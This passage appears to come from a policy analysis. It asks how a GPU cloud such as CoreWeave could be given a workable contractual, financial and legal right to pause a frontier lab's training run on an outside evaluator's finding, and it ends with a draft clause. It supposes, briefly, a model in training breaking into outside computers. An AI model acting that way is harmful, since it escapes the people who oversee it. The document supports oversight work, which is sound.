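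By contrast, *Auditor Fees and Auditor Independence* (2013), by Allen Blay and Marshall Geiger, found that distressed companies that later paid their auditors more were less likely to have received a warning. This could mean that auditors were protecting future income, but companies might also have paid less, or changed auditors, because they had received a warning.

*Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality in China* (2010), by Shimin Chen, Sunny Sun and Donghui Wu, helps to explain the disagreement. They found that from 1995 to 2000 individual auditors were less likely to criticise the accounts of clients who mattered more to them. The pattern was absent from 2001 to 2004, after China had strengthened its rules and the penalties for bad audits. Dependence on a client seems to do more harm where auditors have little to fear from being lenient.

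The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment, which avoids the problem that large and small clients differ in many ways. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), they randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the usual system. In the other, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and a second team repeated some of their measurements.

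Under the usual system, auditors often reported illegal pollution as just within the limit. The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely, and the plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. The experiment changed the payment, the choice of auditor and the checking together, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone.

### Rating agencies and large issuers

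Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of about 800 bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P also began charging issuers, and then they rose to the same level. The increase was limited to bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where a conflict of interest should have the most effect.

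Large issuers bring repeat business, so a credit rating agency has more reason to please them. In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012), Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan studied American mortgage securities issued from 2000 to 2006. At the height of the boom, from 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on securities from large issuers than on those from small issuers with the same rating. The large issuers' securities later lost more of their value, which suggests that their ratings had been too generous.

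*Structured Debt Ratings* (2015), by Matthias Efing and Harald Hau, found a similar bias in more than 6,500 ratings of complex debt. Rating agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business, especially when the debt was hard to assess.

A rating agency's concern for its reputation can outweigh its conflict of interest. In *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation* (2003), Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison studied about 2,000 changes in corporate bond ratings and found no sign that agencies protected their most important clients by downgrading them more slowly. Investors can judge an ordinary company's bonds for themselves and would soon notice a lenient rating, but few could check the rating of a complicated mortgage security.

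### How far the comparison carries over to GPU clouds

Legal liability and reputation seem to keep auditors honest, since an auditor has a legal duty to give an honest opinion, can be sued for a careless one, and would lose clients if investors stopped trusting its audits. These pressures are mostly missing for a GPU cloud, which has no general duty to judge whether its customers' training runs are safe and which labs choose for its machines rather than its judgment. If large clients still sometimes get lenient treatment from auditors and rating agencies, dependence on a large customer could affect a GPU cloud more strongly than these studies found.

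A GPU cloud may also have little capacity to make such judgments. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hillier argues that indebted providers competing on price will spend less on managing risk, and notes that many of the smaller ones lack even basic security certificates. This criticism applies less to CoreWeave, which has invested much more in security and reliability.

The studies could also mislead in the other direction. They measure whether a paid assessor biases its opinion, which has almost no immediate consequences for the assessor and may never be discovered. A GPU cloud has no equivalent of a going-concern warning, so it would have to stop the customer's work, lose the fees and face damages. A provider might therefore decline to suspend even when it had judged the danger honestly, and studies of biased opinions can't show how often that would happen.

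Client size may also affect GPU clouds differently from auditors. Reynolds and Francis thought auditors were stricter with large clients because a failure there would be more damaging. CoreWeave has less to fear from a failure at OpenAI, which would probably bear most of the legal liability. The Chinese results suggest that this could change if the law made providers answerable for ignoring a known danger. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest once the factories no longer chose and paid them, though their technical skill hadn't changed. A GPU cloud can't be separated from its customers' money because its business is renting machines to them, but someone else could decide whether to suspend a run and leave the provider only to carry out the decision.

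## Contract, loan and legal terms that would make a suspension possible

A provider can let someone else decide whether to suspend a customer by agreeing in advance to act on that person's finding. CoreWeave and OpenAI could put such a term in their next order form without reopening the master agreement, since an order form takes precedence over the rest of the agreement. The term would have to expressly override section 9(c), which limits CoreWeave to an indemnity for unlawful use "notwithstanding" anything to the contrary. Order forms are confidential, so outsiders wouldn't know about the term unless the companies published it.

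### A finding from a named outsider

The contract could name an outside evaluator and let CoreWeave suspend a run if the evaluator finds in writing that the run has crossed a defined line, for example because the model has broken into outside computers. CoreWeave wouldn't have to judge the danger itself, and it would need to see only the finding, not OpenAI's code or test results. OpenAI would get some protection too, because CoreWeave couldn't use a vague safety concern to renegotiate the price.

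OpenAI should soon have an outside assessor of some kind. In September 2026 it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord calls for an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's safety controls work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are due to hire these auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

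An auditor who checks a company's controls periodically could easily miss a two-month training run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also addresses companies' safety and security practices, a broader question than whether one run should stop.

An evaluator working inside the lab would be better placed, because they could see a bad test result on the day it came in. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants labs to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026), and Anthropic has begun working with some. Parekh compares these evaluators to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside banks.

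If the lab chooses and pays the evaluator, it recreates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed. Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI assurance services, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the AI auditors. The Gujarat remedy would fit here. A common fund would pay the evaluator a fixed fee, and the lab could not choose or dismiss the evaluator. Even a team costing $20 million a year would add about 0.5% to the $4.1 billion a year that OpenAI's orders are worth.

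The trigger fails if the evaluator stays silent, perhaps for fear that the lab will sue over a mistake, so the contract should protect the evaluator from liability for honest errors.

OpenAI could get much the same result without giving CoreWeave any new right. Section 2(d) already allows a suspension at OpenAI's request, under security standards that are not public. OpenAI could sign a standing request that takes effect when the evaluator makes a finding. The request would have to be irrevocable, because otherwise OpenAI could withdraw it when it was needed.

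### Fees, damages and time

Under the published agreement, OpenAI normally stops paying when CoreWeave suspends its service. If OpenAI agreed to keep paying during a safety pause and to give up any claim for damages, CoreWeave's expected cost for a 30-day pause in the earlier cost model would fall from $955 million to $97 million. If the lenders also agreed not to treat the pause as a default, the cost would fall to $87 million, all of it from the risk that OpenAI leaves. The pause would then be worth its cost to CoreWeave once $q \times s$ reached about 2%, compared with 20% before.

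Most of the cost would move to the lab. OpenAI would pay about $160 million in fees for two weeks of idle machines, and its model would be delayed. That is a lot to ask, although labs sometimes choose to delay. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh.

OpenAI could reduce the cost of a suspension by using the machines for other work, such as serving its users, as long as the training run stayed paused. CoreWeave would then need permission to use its power and network readings to check that the run was still paused, and section 4(i) probably doesn't give it that permission.

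If CoreWeave earned the same during a suspension, it would have less reason to restart the machines quickly. A time limit would address this, and its length could be based on the loan terms. If fees stopped, a suspension of about two weeks would be enough to fail the billing test in the loan behind OpenAI's contract. If fees continued, the next obstacles, judging by the May 2026 loan, would come after 30 and 90 days. A limit of 14 days, which a review panel could extend once to 30, would fit within all of these periods.

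The time limit is too short if the danger takes longer to fix. A short pause mainly gives the lab time to investigate and a court or regulator time to decide what happens next.

The protection from damages has to cover more than OpenAI's own losses. Under section 9(a), CoreWeave must pay for claims that third parties bring against OpenAI because of CoreWeave's breach, negligence or misconduct. A business that lost money while OpenAI's products were down might bring such a claim. If the new term removed this indemnity for safety pauses, the loss would fall on OpenAI or its customers.

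Even with a broad waiver, a provider that acted on a finding it knew to be false would almost certainly have to pay damages. New York's highest court held in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992) that a contract can't excuse a party from liability for gross negligence.

The agreement requires disputes to be heard in Manhattan courts without a jury, and it does not provide for arbitration. A judge could order the machines back on within days, before anyone independent had examined the model. The parties could instead agree to have a small expert panel decide such disputes by a fixed deadline.

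British construction contracts offer a precedent. Since the late 1990s, either side has been able to take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide, and both must comply with the decision until a court or arbitrator rules otherwise. A paused training run is more urgent, so seven days might be reasonable. The two companies could share the panel's fees, which would be trivial compared with the $11 million a day that OpenAI pays CoreWeave. It would be harder to find panel members who understand frontier models and have no ties to any lab.

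### Changes to the loans

A pause that CoreWeave, its customer and a regulator all support could still cause a default under a loan like the one of May 2026. To prevent that, the lenders would have to add an exception (a "carve-out") for safety pauses of up to 30 days during which the customer keeps paying. Such a pause would need no consent, wouldn't count as a suspension of the contract, and wouldn't lock up the deal's spare cash.

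Lenders would charge for this, but the charge needn't be large. Suppose they expect a 5% chance of a safety pause each year, a 10% chance that a pause drives the customer away, and a loss of 20% of the loan if it does. Their expected loss is

$$0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.001$$

or 0.1% of the loan a year. On the $2.3 billion outstanding behind OpenAI's contract, that is $2.3 million. Lenders dislike unfamiliar risks and might ask for more than twice as much. Even a quarter of a percentage point would cost less than $6 million a year on this loan. If CoreWeave paid it on all its contract-backed loans, the cost would be $44 million, a small fraction of its interest bill.

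CoreWeave would find it hard to get lenders to agree to the carve-out, because it would have to persuade a separate group of them for each loan. Adding it to a new loan would be much easier, because the parties are still negotiating the other terms. If only one loan had the carve-out, a pause affecting two deals could still cause a default on the other loan.

A cash reserve that covers more months would help when fees do stop, for instance because a regulator orders a suspension that isn't solely the customer's fault. If the $2.7 billion owed on the May 2026 loan carried CoreWeave's average interest rate of 7.9% and were repaid in equal monthly instalments over five years, interest would be about $18 million a month and principal $45 million.

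The existing reserve, which covers three months' interest and one month's principal, would then hold about $98 million. Covering three months of both would take $188 million, so CoreWeave would have to set aside another $90 million, at a cost of about $7 million a year before any interest earned on it. The reserve would cover only payments to lenders, and CoreWeave would still have to pay rent and wages for an idle data centre. Suspending the contract would also still be a default, even with a full reserve, so the reserve is useful only alongside a carve-out.

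Insurance could replace the fees lost during a suspension. Ordinary business-interruption policies usually require physical damage, so CoreWeave would need a special policy that paid a fixed amount when the named evaluator made a finding. If the chance of a claim were 5% a year, covering a month of OpenAI's fees would cost the insurer an expected $17 million a year. The insurer might charge twice that, or about 0.8% of OpenAI's annual payments, and CoreWeave would presumably pass the premium on to OpenAI.

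No insurer would want to cover a suspension that CoreWeave could start whenever it liked, which is another reason to leave the finding to an outsider. Insurers would also worry that a danger common to several labs could stop all their runs and produce all the claims in the same month. They have almost no history to estimate that risk from, so insurance is probably the least certain of the financial remedies.

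### Why a law should address the provider

The published OpenAI agreement already allows CoreWeave to comply with a binding demand from a regulator that has authority over the company. If a law gave an agency that authority and let it order CoreWeave to stop a particular training run, CoreWeave could obey without renegotiating anything.

Now suppose the law applies only to labs, and OpenAI refuses or stalls when the agency orders it to halt a run. CoreWeave has received no demand, so it gains no right to suspend. The agency could get an injunction against OpenAI, and US federal courts can punish outsiders who knowingly help someone disobey an injunction. But unless the court also named CoreWeave, as section 2(d) requires, the company would have to risk either contempt of court or a breach of contract.

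A law that applied to both OpenAI and CoreWeave would be best. Section 3(c) requires OpenAI to obey all applicable laws, so a run that broke a law on training would also breach the agreement. If OpenAI's breach were the only reason for the regulator's demand, OpenAI would have to keep paying while its machines were off. If the law applied only to providers, CoreWeave would have the right to suspend but would usually lose the fees.

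The law should also work through written demands rather than a general duty to cut off dangerous customers. Section 2(d) has no clear exception for such a statutory duty, and the duty would again leave the provider to judge which customers are dangerous.

A rule covering every provider would stop a lab from moving its run to a more lenient one, at least within the same country. It wouldn't affect a lab that trains on its own machines unless it covered those too. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted oversight to include companies that supply their own computing power, and thought many countries would need to adopt it to keep AI work from moving abroad.

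### Where the law stands

No law now in force appears to give an agency this power over a GPU cloud with an American customer.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who has to act | Could it stop a run at a GPU cloud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal on cloud customers, January 2024 | Apparently never finalised | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Only for some foreign customers |
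| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | No |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Developers of those models | Doubtful before release |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Six signatories, none a specialised GPU cloud | No |
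| Amodei's proposal, November 2026 | An outline for legislation | Frontier labs | Yes, by an order to the lab |

The 2024 proposal comes closest in form because it addresses the provider. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, along with measures to restrict access for people who use the cloud for cyberattacks. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that providers would also have had to report when foreign customers used their services for large AI training. Commerce could have imposed bans or conditions on customers from certain foreign jurisdictions. These rules would not have covered OpenAI because it is an American company. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed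 the proposal as not enacted in March 2025.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* builds on these duties by recommending that developers also produce regular risk reports and undergo independent evaluation. Neither state law lets an official halt a training run, but both could help a contract's suspension terms work. A published safety framework gives an evaluator a written standard to apply, and the lab can hardly call its own standard unreasonable.

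The European Commission has stronger powers. It can test general-purpose models, restrict or withdraw them from the EU market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers may dispute how far that exemption protects an unfinished model. These powers also apply to developers, not to the owners of the machines they use.

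The accord creates no legal duties, though its text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. According to Mascellino, President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Amodei's plan goes much further and would let the government block an internal training run as well as a release. Parekh describes it as close to a licence to train. Amodei would base the decision on whether a model's capabilities had outpaced its safeguards, instead of capping computing power. OpenAI published its own call for limits on the same day but proposed no government role or enforcement.

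For the next year or two, contracts may be the only realistic way to give a GPU cloud a usable right to suspend a training run. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have also been poorly received outside Anthropic.

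One recent federal policy weighs against a suspension. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a national-security memorandum says agencies are instructed to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable an AI system that American forces depend on. If CoreWeave suspended a lab's whole reservation, it might accidentally disable such a system. Pausing only the machines used for training would avoid most of this problem.

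### Objections to private suspension powers

A company that rents out machines has no obvious right to decide which research may continue. It might suspend a run out of panic or to escape an underpriced contract. Officials could also privately press it to stop a run they had no legal power to stop. Parekh reports a similar worry in Amodei's plan, which calls for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive government decisions. The lab would have even less protection from a provider acting alone than from an agency, since it couldn't demand a hearing or see the reasons.

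This is a strong argument against the broad discretion in some standard terms. It is weaker against a clause that requires a finding by an outside evaluator, limits the suspension to two weeks and gives the lab a quick review of the decision. Some risk remains, because whoever appoints the evaluator gains influence over the lab.

The provider's other customers are a harder problem. Microsoft and Meta are large CoreWeave customers that also train their own models. Either could gain from a delay at OpenAI, and CoreWeave would know this without being told. A hyperscaler that rents machines to a lab may itself compete with the lab directly.

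Heim and colleagues expected oversight of compute providers to have a limited effect on competition, because it would apply only to very large providers and to projects costing at least tens of millions of dollars. That should reassure smaller companies, but the competition that matters here is among the largest. A lab would find it harder to use an evaluator against a rival if several competing labs, or a public body, had chosen the evaluator.

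Providers that agreed to refuse the same lab might also break antitrust law, which prohibits some joint boycotts. Each provider could safely adopt its own clause, but only a law could clearly authorise them to act together.

Labs might refuse to sign terms that allow suspension. OpenAI had enough bargaining power in 2025 to remove nearly every right to suspend, and a lab can choose a provider that doesn't ask for one. The best hope may be that one lab volunteers. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, and that its responsible practices have often spread to rivals who compete for the same recruits. A lab that takes this view should find it fairly easy to accept a limited pause clause. The clause would also make the lab's promise to stop more credible, because someone else could hold the lab to it.

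### A worked clause

In plain words, a clause for a contract like OpenAI's might read:

1. The provider must pause a training run if the named evaluator finds in writing that the model has broken into computers without permission, or that it has reached a danger level in the customer's own safety framework without the safeguards that the framework requires.
2. If someone publishes credible evidence of either, the provider may ask the evaluator to investigate. The evaluator must answer within 48 hours. If the customer refuses access, that counts as a finding.
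3. The pause covers only the machines used for that run. The customer must identify them, and the provider may use its power and network readings to check that the run has stopped.
4. The customer keeps paying. A pause made in good faith is not a breach, and the provider owes no damages for it.
5. The pause ends after 14 days unless the customer agrees to more, the review panel extends it once to 30 days, or a court or regulator orders otherwise.
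6. Either side may ask the panel to review the finding. The panel must decide within seven days. If it rejects the finding, the run restarts, and the provider adds the lost time to the end of the contract free of charge.
7. The evaluator may enforce this clause, and the parties may not change it without the evaluator's consent. A customer that resells the capacity must include the same clause in its own contract.
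8. This clause overrides anything else in the agreement.

The word "must" in the first line leaves CoreWeave no discretion, which makes it harder for the customer to blame the company or for a competitor to influence it. A duty owed only to OpenAI would probably go unenforced, because OpenAI is unlikely to sue CoreWeave for failing to switch off the machines. The seventh line therefore lets the evaluator go to court. It also covers hyperscalers that rent machines on a lab's behalf.

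Under the sixth line, CoreWeave would compensate the lab with machine time because its lenders might object to a cash refund. CoreWeave should have repaid the debt on those machines by the end of the contract, so a free week then would cost it only what another customer would have paid to use them.

In the earlier hypothetical, a research group reports that a model in training has broken into outside computers, and the report is disputed. Under the clause, the report alone would not stop the run, because the group is not the named evaluator. If the group published on a Monday and CoreWeave asked for an investigation that day, the evaluator would have until Wednesday to check OpenAI's logs.

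If the evaluator confirmed the break-in, CoreWeave would pause the run that Wednesday. OpenAI could go to the panel at once and have a decision a week later. It would pay at most about $80 million in fees for that week, which assumes the run occupied every machine it rents from CoreWeave. If the panel rejected the finding, OpenAI would get the week back in 2031. If the panel upheld it, a regulator would have at least another week to act on a confirmed incident.

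The clause would work less well if the report warned that the finished model could help someone make a weapon. Testing for that can take weeks, and an evaluator who couldn't reach a conclusion in 48 hours would have to let the run continue. The clause could instead allow a pause on reasonable suspicion, as Nebius's standard terms do, but then more harmless runs would be stopped by mistake, and a competitor could more easily trigger a false alarm.

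Like any suspension by a single provider, the pause would also do little if OpenAI could move the run to another provider whose contract lacked the clause.
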